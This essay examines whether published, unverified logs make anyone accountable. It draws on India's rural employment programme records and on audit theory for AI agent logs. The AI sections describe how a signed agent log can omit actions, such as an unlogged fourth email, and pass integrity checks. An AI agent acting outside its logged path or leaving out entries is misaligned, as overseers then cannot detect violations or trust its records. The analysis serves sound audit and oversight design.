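# Do published logs give accountability when nobody verifies the entries?

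## How a published record is supposed to lead to accountability

Governments and companies keep records of what their staff, contractors and machines do, and some publish them. A ministry may post every wage it has paid to workers on a public works project. A software company may keep, and might one day publish, a list of every email its automated assistant has sent. A record like this, with one entry for each action in order of time, is a log. The person, agency or company whose conduct the log should expose is the audited party. Very often, the audited party or someone who works for it writes the entries. An entry that the audited party has made and that no independent person or record has confirmed is an unverified entry. Scholars of public administration have long asked whether publishing such entries makes anyone accountable, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently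 encountered the same question.

### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to England after the Norman Conquest. In 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents assessed and listed in the Domesday Books. Since then the relationship has almost reversed, and authorities now owe the account to their citizens. Unlike the property holders, whose possessions the king's agents recorded, a modern agency commonly writes the account by which the public will judge it.

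Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Because the explanation must be addressed to a particular forum, Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Open government may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any specific forum will examine that information.

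Scholars disagree about the last element. Some would say that reporting, debate and a verdict are enough. Bovens agrees with those who also require possible sanctions, because the possibility, even if never used, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", which also covers career-ending publicity and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

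Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, keeps both the weaker and the stronger senses of accountability, calling them soft and hard. Soft accountability, or answerability, requires an institution to explain itself. Hard accountability adds sanctions. Fox also distinguishes clear from opaque transparency. Clear transparency gives reliable information about how an institution performs, who in it is responsible for what, and where the money goes. Opaque transparency is disclosure that does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice, including published information that turns out to be unreliable. A database with millions of entries can therefore be opaque in Fox's sense, and a reader cannot judge whether it is from its size or level of detail. The distinction has some practical importance because institutions often respond to demands for accountability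 with more transparency, as U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, observes.

### From an event to a consequence

A published record is supposed to lead to accountability in six steps. An event occurs, someone writes an entry about it, the entry is published, and somebody reads it. A forum then judges whether the conduct was acceptable, and the actor faces a consequence.

Earlier work has concentrated on the later steps from published record to accountability. DemocracySpot's *Open Data and Citizen Engagement* discusses a causal chain from information to citizen action that Lieberman and colleagues set out in 2013. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, a reply to an article on open government data, names two conditions, publicity (the data must reach people) and political agency (those people must have some means of acting on it). Both start from information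 that is already public, but when entries are unverified, the process may fail at an earlier step.

India's rural employment programme is a large example. The National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 (NREGA, later MGNREGA) promised rural households up to 100 days a year of paid manual work on public works. *What VB-G RAM G Changes For Rural Workers*, published by Outlook India, reports that more than 50 million households worked under it in the financial year 2025–26. The programme recorded and reported its transactions through a database called a management information system (MIS). In The Hindu, Dhorajiwala and Rajendran describe it as the country's first real-time, transaction-based system for public works that the public could consult. It covered each step from a worker's request for work to the wage, with details of individual workers in around 250,000 village councils. On 1 July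 2026 a new law replaced NREGA and raised the guarantee to 125 days. The preamble to *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2025) again promises MIS dashboards and "proactive public disclosures". Researchers learned almost everything they know about the entries under the older Act.

In an invented example, the programme's website shows that Lakshmi, from a village in Andhra Pradesh, earned ₹1,800 for six days' work on a pond, from 7 to 12 September 2026. That is ₹300 a day, the lowest wage under the new law, according to The Pioneer's *MGNREGA replaced by VB-G RAM G as new rural jobs scheme begins* (2026). A government-appointed field assistant in the village uploaded the muster roll, the attendance sheet the programme uses to calculate wages.

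The chain can fail at the event, if Lakshmi never went to the pond and nobody dug there that week, so the entry describes work that never happened. It can fail at the entry, if she worked all six days but the assistant typed four, which costs her ₹600. It can fail at publication, if the website carries only district totals or gives a true date under a false heading. India's MIS had this last kind of fault. Dhorajiwala and Rajendran point out that its "Payment Date" column did not give the date the worker received the money.

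Problems with reading the record attract less notice. Lakshmi may have no phone, or may never learn that the page exists. A stranger who opens the page may not understand it, because the MIS had no data dictionary (a list explaining what each column means) and no clear link between a household's job card and the order that transferred its wages.

Even if she reads the entry and complains, judgement can fail. The official must weigh her word against the muster roll, and if the money has gone missing, he may be unable to tell whether the assistant, the bank or the post office lost it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Masiero and Maiorano (2016), in *Empowering wageseekers?*, describe a version of it in NREGA, where one set of agencies ran the works and another paid the wages. Even if the official finds in her favour, nothing may follow. In Andhra Pradesh, Masiero and Maiorano found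 no formal mechanism that made field assistants answer for the muster rolls. The MIS calculated compensation for late wages from the misleading payment date, so the sums were too low, and according to Dhorajiwala and Rajendran, workers did not receive even those.

Outsiders can find some of these failures more easily than others. An unanswered complaint or a decision that nobody carried out leaves a trace, but a false entry may not. The entry "six days, ₹1,800" looks the same whether Lakshmi dug for six days or stayed at home.

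### Accuracy, completeness and integrity

A record can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An entry is accurate if the event it records happened as described. If Lakshmi spent that week at a wedding in another district, her entry is inaccurate.

A record is complete when it includes every event that it should. Dhorajiwala and Rajendran describe officials who kept a worker's written request for work out of the MIS until central funds arrived, although the law required them to provide work within a fixed time of the request. Even if every entry in the system were true, the record would not show the breach.

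Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it. If a clerk goes back to the muster roll a month later and changes Lakshmi's six days to four, the record loses its integrity, even if four was the right number. A false entry keeps its integrity as long as nobody changes it.

Auditors have an established version of part of this scheme. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites ISA 315, an international auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event). To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry and looks for the event behind it. To test completeness, the auditor must start from an outside source, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. A citizen who has only the website can test occurrence by picking an entry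 and visiting the pond it describes, but he can't test completeness because he has no outside source to start from.

### The logs of AI agents

Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* defines AI agents as AI systems that can pursue goals in the world under limited supervision. Most of them now rely on a language model, which only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named piece of software with particular inputs, such as a request to send a given file to a given address. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, carries out the tool call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The harness usually writes the log as well, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole inquiry on this fact. The company that deploys an agent normally also chooses or supplies the harness, so the log comes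 from the party being audited, much as a muster roll does.

The case for keeping such logs is strong. Chan notes that people may recognise an agent's behaviour as harmful only long after it occurred, when a log may be the best remaining account of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, so that authorised parties can reconstruct what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says the record should be sufficient to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Bovens's forum still has to ask those questions, and Chan warns that information does not reduce risk unless somebody has a process for acting on it.

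Zhao constructs a case to show that an agent's log can pass integrity checks without being complete. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. Its log carries a digital signature, and each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit to a single entry would break the sequence. The log passes both checks and lists three outgoing emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own record of deliveries, which lists four from the same account. An auditor with only the signed log would have had no reason to look for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account; the records do not settle which, and Zhao leaves the question open. No agent ran in this example, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

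In the Indian case, Lakshmi knows whether she dug the pond. An AI agent's action may have no such witness, and Zhao observes that by default only the agent's own log records each thing it does.

### Discipline or false credibility

One position holds that publishing entries disciplines the person who writes them, even if nobody has verified them. The field assistant knows that Lakshmi, her neighbours, a journalist or a rival of the village head can open the page. On this view, the chance that someone will check any given line gives him a reason to enter the truth, so nobody needs to check them all. Dhorajiwala and Rajendran, despite their complaints, credit the MIS with enabling "any citizen" to monitor the programme. Bovens describes the mechanism behind this argument, in which actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies beforehand.

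He also gives the suggestive example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So the prospect of readers can affect the people being reported on even when few readers act.

The example supports self-written logs less than it first appears to, because inspectors wrote those reports. A head teacher who feared a bad report had to improve the school, or at least the inspector's impression of it. The field assistant writes his own log, so he can more easily improve the entry instead of the work.

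The opposing view is that publication spreads the writer's own account and makes it more credible, because readers see names, dates and exact sums on an official page and take the detail for proof. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this view to AI agents and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

Dai and colleagues measured a similar misplaced trust in language models. They gave three models the records of agents' coding runs, had them quote the passages on which their answers relied, and asked which of those passages rested on more than the agent's own words. They then used a mechanical rule to identify who had written each passage. The models overstated the share of their citations that had such support by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. The result is at most a hint about human readers, but it counts against relying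 on an AI reviewer to judge which entries in a firm's logs to believe.

Both sides accept that an audited party can publish a falsehood. They disagree about how likely it is that someone who knows better will compare the entry with what happened, and whether the writer expects this. Lakshmi's entry names a person who knows the truth. A false entry is a risk to the assistant if he thinks that she will read it and that somebody will listen to her. If he thinks she will never see it, or if she has agreed to lend her name for a share of the money, publication carries no risk for him, and his figures gain credibility from appearing on the ministry's website.

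## What an unverified entry can and cannot prove

How much a reader should believe an entry depends partly on what its writer could have written instead. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with a salesman or company manager rather than an official as the example. In their models, a sender knows the facts and reports to a receiver, who doesn't know them and must act on the report. The conclusions depend heavily on whether the receiver can check the report.

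### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can keep quiet or be vague, but he cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a written guarantee. Grossman argues that a buyer should assume a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

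Suppose a village office had funds to dig four ponds, and the district pays it ₹100,000 for each pond that the district believes it dug. The district thinks every number from zero to four is equally likely. The office can show an inspector any pond it dug, but it can't show one it didn't dig. If the district assumed that an office showing no ponds had dug the average number, it would pay for two ponds, or ₹200,000. An office with three or four ponds would earn more by showing them. Only offices with zero, one or two ponds would then stay silent, and they average one pond, so an office with two would show them. The average among silent offices would then drop to half a pond, worth ₹50,000, so an office with one pond would show it. Only an office that dug nothing has no reason to come forward, so the district can safely pay a silent office nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

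Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. As long as the buyer acts on what he hears, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a buyer who cannot tell how many pieces the salesman holds, but did not study that case himself.

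Readers of logs usually don't know how much there was to report. Someone who sees three emails in an agent's log cannot tell whether there were three to report or four, so an omission leaves no visible gap. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed company managers who may have learned something about their firm's prospects. Shareholders cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Managers therefore disclose what is favourable and withhold the rest, and they get away with some of it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that disclosure stays incomplete when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows.

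A record can also be too long for readers to take in. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items, up to that limit. Even if a ministry publishes every row of its database, whoever designs the summary page that most people read can select the flattering ones.

### When nobody can check the statement

Without an inspector, the village office can claim four ponds however many it dug, and since four brings the largest payment, every office claims four. The district learns nothing from the claims, so it keeps its original estimate of two ponds and pays every office ₹200,000. An office that dug all four gets half of what it earned, while one that dug none is paid ₹200,000 for no work. Grossman reaches the same conclusion for goods whose sellers can offer neither checkable statements nor guarantees, where the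 best and the worst sell at the same price. He treats quality as fixed in advance. If digging costs money, the result is worse, because an office that will receive ₹200,000 either way has no financial reason to dig.

Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to check "cheap talk". Such statements can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the report becomes more informative as their interests converge.

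The pond example can illustrate this with one change. Suppose the district no longer pays by the pond. Instead, it uses its estimate of the number of ponds to plan the village's water supply, and the office wants that estimate to be exactly one too high. The district can't believe a precise count, since an office with two ponds would claim three. The less precise reports "none" and "some" can still be believed. When the office reports "some", the district estimates 2.5 ponds, the average of one to four. An office with no ponds wants an estimate of one. Reporting "none" gives an estimate of zero, which misses by 1, while reporting "some" misses by 1.5, so the office tells the truth. An office with any ponds prefers to report "some", which is also true.

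People who hold officials to account can't count on shared interests of this kind. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, both do as well as they would if the sender's messages were unrelated to the truth. A field assistant who pockets the wages of absent workers is close to this case. One who gains nothing from errors is near the opposite extreme, and his entries deserve a good deal of belief. But readers can't tell from the programme's website which kind of assistant typed the muster roll.

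*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places checkable statements and cheap talk at the two ends of a continuum, and most official logs fall between them. The writer of a false entry may lose his job, but only if someone checks the entry. Grossman describes a way to make an uncheckable claim more credible. A lawyer who cannot prove his skill can offer to charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. A company could similarly promise to pay its client for every email the client finds missing from an agent's log. The client would still need outside evidence to find a missing email.

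Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and a neutral signal should not change a reader's beliefs. The same comparison determines how much an entry in the middle of the continuum is worth. Suppose a reader gives even odds that an office is honest, and honest offices always publish clean records. If dishonest offices always do too, a clean record leaves the chance of honesty at 50%. If one dishonest office in five publishes something incriminating by mistake, a clean record raises the chance to about 56%. If nine in ten do, it rises to 91%. An entry is therefore better evidence when a guilty writer would find it hard to produce, and including names, dates and exact sums does not make it much harder.

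### Three verdicts and a proof

Zhao asks the stricter question of when records settle a claim about an AI agent for certain. The claim must first be definite enough to test, which means naming the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" names none of these, so records cannot settle it. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

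An auditor can return one of three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a stated policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one genuine action broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents*, which applied it to single actions and proved that a log lacking one required field can leave a policy uncheckable, no matter how many events the log contains.

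Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never enters an action that did not happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the proofs assume the approval came from the account's holder. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

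The central lemma is that if two worlds leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with proper approval, and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The log lists the same two approved emails in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the log alone whether the agent sent the third.

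Three corollaries follow from the lemma. The one on coverage applies when the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any of the independent records that the rule uses. In that case, the rule can never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the same history with one forbidden action added and left out of the log would produce the same records, so the lemma applies. Someone who has only the audited party's own log is always in this position, even if the log is long and shows no violations.

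The corollary on integrity extends the result to sealed logs. The audited party may sign its entries, link them by fingerprints (a hash chain) and give an outsider a copy of the latest fingerprint. But every check will still pass if the party never recorded an action.

The remaining corollary, on authorization, covers policies that require a person to approve each action and its particulars, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If only the audited party recorded the approval, or the independent record leaves out the recipient, there is a twin world with the same records in which nobody approved sending that email to that recipient, so again no sound rule can return "supported". For example, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window is evidence that the window registered a click, but it doesn't establish that a person approved the email.

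The mathematics here is not difficult, and an experienced accountant could have predicted most of the results. It is useful because it states the premises explicitly, so a reader can see which ones a particular log fails to satisfy.

Disproving a claim from records is much easier than proving it. If the records show one action that needed approval, and a complete, independent list of approvals contains none that covers it, the claim that every such action was approved must be false.

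### An agent's emails in March

Zhao places the fourth email in a longer worked example, again with constructed records and no running agent. A firm states that a person approves every external email. So that an auditor can test this, Zhao narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a grant, a permission from an authorization server that specifies the recipient and the fingerprint of the attached file. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, though one approval may cover a batch of files for the same recipient. The evidence is the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The example goes through five states of evidence, which Zhao labels A to E.

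In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it also lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. A configuration does not record what anyone sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

State B adds an email of 4 March. At 10:02:11 the server logged a person's approval to send a particular file to a particular recipient. Four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient, and the fingerprint it computed for the attachment matched that of the approved file. The agent's log agrees with both. This email complied, but the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor would have to match every other delivery the same way.

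In State C, an email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under a user's name, but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it holds none for this email, it contradicts the claim about March. This doesn't prove that the user never meant to send the file. He may well have clicked the button, but P-7 required a grant.

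In State D, the auditor examines an email. The agent's log lists no grant for it and omits the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains an approval, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a failure in its own right.

State E is the fourth email, which the gateway recorded but the signed log lacks. The server holds no grant for it, which would count against the agent if the agent sent it, but people share the agent's account and one of them may have sent it. This case too can't be decided until another record identifies the sender, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to the gateway.

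In both State C and State E, the gateway recorded a delivery from the account and the server held no grant. The states differ in whether the agent's own log has an entry for sending the email. The log has one for the 6 March email, so that email contradicts the firm's claim, but it has none for the fourth email. If the firm's staff had removed the 6 March entry before anyone saw it, the auditor would have had to return the milder verdict. A self-written record can therefore help convict its writer but can never clear him on its own, so a guilty writer has good reason to leave things out.

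Whether a firm benefits from omitting an entry depends on the consequences of an undecidable verdict. Zhao leaves open for discussion who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks information, and whether that lack should ever count as a violation. Grossman's apples example suggests an answer for the fourth email. The gateway has made the gap visible, and the firm can find out who sent the message far more easily than the auditor can, so a forum could reasonably presume the worst until the firm explains. Someone who holds only the self-written log can't see the gap, so they can't apply that presumption. The lost log in State D is a harder case. Treating the loss as proof of guilt would punish a firm for a storage fault, but if the penalty for losing a log is lighter than the penalty for a proven violation, a firm with something to hide will prefer to lose the log.

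### What publication achieves without verification

Under Zhao's result, publication still has plenty of uses, all of which involve contradiction. Some entries are admissions, and these are easier to believe than entries that flatter the writer, because he had little reason to make them up. But the reader has to work out whom an entry damages. Writing "four days" beside Lakshmi's name when she worked six costs her ₹600 and costs the assistant nothing, though it may make him look frugal and careful. An official may also admit a small fault in the hope that nobody looks for a larger one.

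Publication also commits the writer to a story before he knows what evidence will turn up. Say the assistant has posted that Lakshmi dug from 7 to 12 September, and in December a hospital register shows that she was on a ward on the 9th. If someone kept a copy of the page, he cannot now move her work to the following week. Had he published nothing, he could have waited for the register and then chosen his dates. Detail proves nothing on its own, but it makes a false entry easier to disprove. A hospital register, a bus ticket or a wedding photograph could contradict "six days at the pond, 7 to 12 September", but not "some work in September".

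Late explanations can also be revealing. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon (1988) considers managers who disclose that matters are not as bad as feared after investors learn bad news from another source. The reassurance shows that the managers had been withholding information. A firm would reveal the same thing if it answered the discovery of a fourth email with a detailed record of why the email was harmless.

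Published entries may also contradict one another. If Lakshmi appears on the same morning at a pond and at a road site 40 kilometres away, at least one entry is wrong. Something is also wrong if an agent's log records a file leaving the firm at 10:02 and the agent first opening it at 10:05. Anyone with the data and a little programming skill can search for such conflicts without visiting a village or seeing a mail server. But a conflict doesn't show which entry is false, and the cause may be a typing error or two women with the same name. A competent forger can also run the same search before publishing, so the absence of conflicts is only modest evidence of honesty, and it becomes weaker as the checking tools become easier to obtain.

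### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that the audited party omits actions but never invents them is reasonable for emails that a firm wants to hide. It fits a wage record poorly, because each entry releases money and someone may be tempted to add workers who never came. A developer who must show that it ran 500 safety tests has a similar reason to invent the last hundred. Invented entries can also arise without dishonesty. If a harness writes its log entry when the model requests an email, and the mail server then rejects the message, the log lists an email that nobody received. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted both fabrications and omissions in a harness's log, so ruling out invented entries simplifies the model and does not describe how logs work in practice.

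The corollaries still hold if the audited party can invent entries. More histories could then lie behind any given set of records, but the pairs of worlds used in the proofs are still among them, so a self-written log still cannot receive the verdict "supported". Contradictions become harder to prove, however, because Zhao's proof that one exception suffices assumes that the audited party never fabricates an action. Without that assumption, an incriminating entry no longer proves by itself that the action occurred. An employee might have planted it to discredit a colleague. In State C, the gateway confirms that the email of 6 March went out, but only the agent's log attributes it to the agent.

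Invention matters more for claims that something happened, such as "Lakshmi worked six days", than for claims that every action complied with a policy. Zhao's verdicts concern compliance claims, which a few invented compliant actions cannot make false. But if entries can be invented, the same-records argument applies directly to Lakshmi's entry, which is then undecidable for anyone without other evidence.

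The email example shows that the assumption of independent writers is weaker than it looks. The firm's identity team supplies the log of grants, its IT department supplies the log of deliveries, and no outsider holds a fingerprint of the agent's log. Zhao can call the server and gateway independent because the audited party is only the agent and the team that runs it. That is reasonable if the firm's directors want to know whether the team followed the policy. But for a regulator or an injured client, the audited party is the firm, and all three logs come from inside it. An executive with authority over all three teams could arrange for their logs to agree.

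Independent writers also make honest mistakes, and the effect depends on which record is wrong. If the gateway misses a delivery, a violation may stay hidden. If the server loses a grant, an email that complied looks like a violation. The auditor in State D knew that an hour of the server's log was missing. If the server had instead lost a single grant without anyone noticing, the auditor would have declared the claim contradicted, and the firm would have been blamed for someone else's bad record-keeping. The assumption about approvals can also fail, because people share passwords. Zhao acknowledges that even a genuine approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

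Ordinary error rates make a "supported" verdict very hard to reach. If an agent sends 10,000 emails and the gateway misses one in a thousand, the auditor should expect about ten unrecorded emails, and the claim is undecidable under the strict rule. The verdict would be the same with no gateway, although a forum that has to reach a decision would much rather have 9,990 checked emails than none. Professional auditors deal with this through sampling and materiality, a judgement about how large an error must be to matter. Zhao deliberately leaves both aside. An undecidable verdict would be more useful if it came with an estimate of how much is missing.

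Zhao also has not tested the method on real auditors. The proposed test is to plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, sign the shortened log again and count how often people reach the right verdict. Even a flawless gateway records only what passes through it, so an agent that finds another route out of the firm will appear in neither log. Zhao therefore presents the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

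## How entries are made in India's employment programme, and how false ones get in

A line on NREGA's website such as "six days, ₹1,800" was the last in a series of entries. A household registered, a worker asked for work, an official put her on a muster roll, and so on until a bank received her wages. The programme's own staff made almost all of these entries, and the software checked each one mainly against the entries before it. *Misguiding Information System*, an opinion article in Millennium Post, describes the principle that nobody could carry out a step in the database without completing the previous one.

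The details varied by state and year. Most states used a national management information system run by the National Informatics Centre, a government agency. Andhra Pradesh used its own, built by Tata Consultancy Services, from 2006 until the central government decided in 2021–22 that the state must join the national one.

### From job card to payment

A household applied for a job card at its village council or at the office of the block, the next tier of government. The card listed the household's members and had spaces for their work and pay. An official then made an electronic copy. Siraj Dutta, who worked on the programme in the eastern state of Jharkhand, explained in The Wire that the software allowed only people named on an electronic card to work. This stopped officials from paying someone with no card, but not from making a card for a household that did not exist or using the card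 of one that had moved away. Millennium Post reports people working on other people's cards in almost every state. In such cases the work may well have been done, but the entry has the wrong person's name. In Jharkhand, a block official could also delete a real card from his own login, but only someone with the state government's login could restore it.

The legal guarantee depended on the next entry, the request for work. A worker who asked for work and got none within 15 days was due an unemployment allowance, but a local official entered the date from which the 15 days were counted. According to Millennium Post, officials routinely refused to give workers dated receipts and entered false dates so that no allowance would fall due. Dhorajiwala and Rajendran found that some officials kept requests out of the MIS until funds arrived. Suppose 40 households in Lakshmi's village ask for work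 in April and the village has money for 25. If the official enters only 25 requests, the website will show that 25 households asked for work and 25 got it. Every entry will be true, but the website will have no record that the other 15 households asked.

Unmet demand of this kind was probably common. Ravallion (2019), in *Is a Decentralized Right-to-Work Policy Feasible?*, points to evidence that local leaders in poor areas often rationed the work, and argues that this can happen even when the central government wants to honour the guarantee. A poor district's records showing no unmet demand are therefore weak evidence that everyone who wanted work got it. The software also left out some demand. According to Dutta, the ministry changed the MIS in the second half of 2016–17 so that nobody could enter a household's requests beyond 100 days. The law set no such limit on requests, but a household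 that had asked for 100 days and been given only 60 could no longer have further requests recorded.

Workers could once turn up at a site without registering, and someone there wrote their names on a blank muster roll issued by the block office. Amendments to the law in January 2014 introduced electronic muster rolls, according to *A Short History of MGNREGA* (Drèze and Rahul R., 2025). From then on, software filled in the names of workers assigned to a project, but only if the database held a job card and bank details for each worker and a location for the project. An official printed the resulting sheet.

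This made it harder to slip in a friend's name at the end of the week, but also harder to add someone who had actually come to work. In Jharkhand, Dutta wrote, the rolls reached most sites days after work had begun, and at almost every site some workers were missing from them. Nobody could add their names by hand, so they were likely to go unpaid. The rolls could still include ghost workers, people who are listed but never come, if an official had registered them in advance.

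At the site a supervisor marked attendance, and at the end of the week somebody typed the marks into the MIS. The software could not check whether a mark was true. Masiero and Maiorano's *MGNREGA, Power Politics, and Computerization in Andhra Pradesh* (2017) draws on 68 interviews with officials, software designers, workers and volunteers, most of them in 2013 and 2014. Workers said that getting onto the roll depended on the field assistant and that they had no way of knowing whether their names were on it. One said that a mate, the leader of a group of 15 to 20 workers, could withhold someone's pay by leaving out their name. The state's software matched every worker to a job card number to keep out ghost workers, but it could not detect that a real worker was missing.

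In Andhra Pradesh an engineer then measured the work, and the measurement set the wage. A volunteer described workers whom the programme had sent to the same pond for months, although they had reached solid rock. They were paid ₹40 to ₹50 a day instead of ₹160 because the measurements showed so little digging. The measurements may have been accurate, but in the record people breaking rock looked like slow diggers. Volunteers had asked the department to classify the land as rocky and months later had no answer. The state's system had a place to record the soil type. The India Forum's *Costs of Centralisation in MGNREGA* (2023), by two researchers at the transparency group LibTech India, reports that the national system has none, which can cost workers on hard ground 10% to 30% of their wages.

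The software used the attendance records to produce a wage list and a fund transfer order, which two officials signed. According to Millennium Post, the website counted the wages as paid once the second official had signed, which is why its "Payment Date" misled readers. The money might still not reach workers. When Dutta wrote, banks and post offices had still not accepted more than 400,000 transfers from 2016–17. Some workers in Andhra Pradesh had to prove their identity by fingerprint to collect their wages. One told Masiero and Maiorano about collecting nothing for five months because the fingerprint device often failed.

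Officials could hide a late payment by recording the work as done later than it was. Drèze and Rahul R. note that some states did this. They suspect it partly explains why the national totals for 2023–24 show a fair amount of work in July, which is surprising because the monsoon covers most of India then.

Checks on the order of entries do more to stop careless people than dishonest ones. An official who controls the first entry can supply all the later ones in the right order. The checks will therefore stop a real worker with a wrong account number but pass an invented worker whose records are well prepared.

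### Errors that nobody typed

The website could be wrong even if every muster roll were correct, because software calculates the totals it displays. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), came across this problem in Andhra Pradesh in 2012. Its auditors compared the transaction data for four districts with the published reports and found "huge discrepancies". Tata Consultancy Services then explained that the files covered only the computer centres that worked online. The auditors received fuller data between September and November and repeated the analysis, but the wage orders still did not match the wages on the website.

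One cause was software that, for some unskilled horticultural work, divided the total amount paid, including advances, by ₹80 and treated the result as the number of days worked. An advance of ₹8,000 would have become 100 days of work, even if nobody had started working.

The auditors could easily have missed the absent centres because the state had sent no control totals, the sums that let a recipient check that a file is complete. The omission also mattered for social audits, in which villagers hear the records read out, because the state supplied the same kind of data for them every month. In its replies of December 2012 and February 2013, the state government promised to provide control totals, document how the software calculated each report, and set up approval procedures for the reports. It also said it would move the horticultural spending to the heading for materials and skilled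 labour.

These repairs were sensible and would make the website match the muster rolls more closely, but some of the rolls were themselves flawed. In the sub-district of Raptadu, the auditors found material inserted into the rolls for 27 of the 101 works they checked. Elsewhere they found missing signatures and many overwritten figures.

The definition of a workday can also make the totals misleading. After Andhra Pradesh joined the national MIS, the software counted a day as a workday if the worker's name was on the roll, even if she was absent. The LibTech researchers describe a woman who was on the rolls for 99 days but worked on only 82 of them. She had not known about the work on the other days because she lived far from the site. The system would not let her work the 18 days she had left, a loss of about ₹3,600. Without anyone lying about her attendance, the total for days of employment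 would have included 17 days that the programme never provided.

### The records compared with what households said

The most detailed test of the entries comes from Orissa (now Odisha), in eastern India. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) compared the official records with what the people named in them said. The website gave each worker's name and address, the days worked and the amount paid. It released these data one project at a time, so the two economists used software to copy the pages in bulk, according to the Center for Global Development. Without publication, they would have needed the government's permission to see the entries they wanted to test.

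They sampled work recorded for 1,938 households between 1 March and 30 June 2007 in three districts, in blocks along the border with Andhra Pradesh. In January and February 2008, their interviewers tried to ask every adult in these households what work they had done and what they had received. They could not try to reach 439 households, mainly because of tension over a mining company and a request by Maoist rebels to stay out of certain areas. Of the rest, they established the status of 1,408. Eighty of these did not exist, had died or had left for good, and three neighbours had to confirm each case and give their own names. The other 1,328 gave interviews. In 507 of these households, nobody had worked for the programme in those four months, although the official records listed work for every household in the sample.

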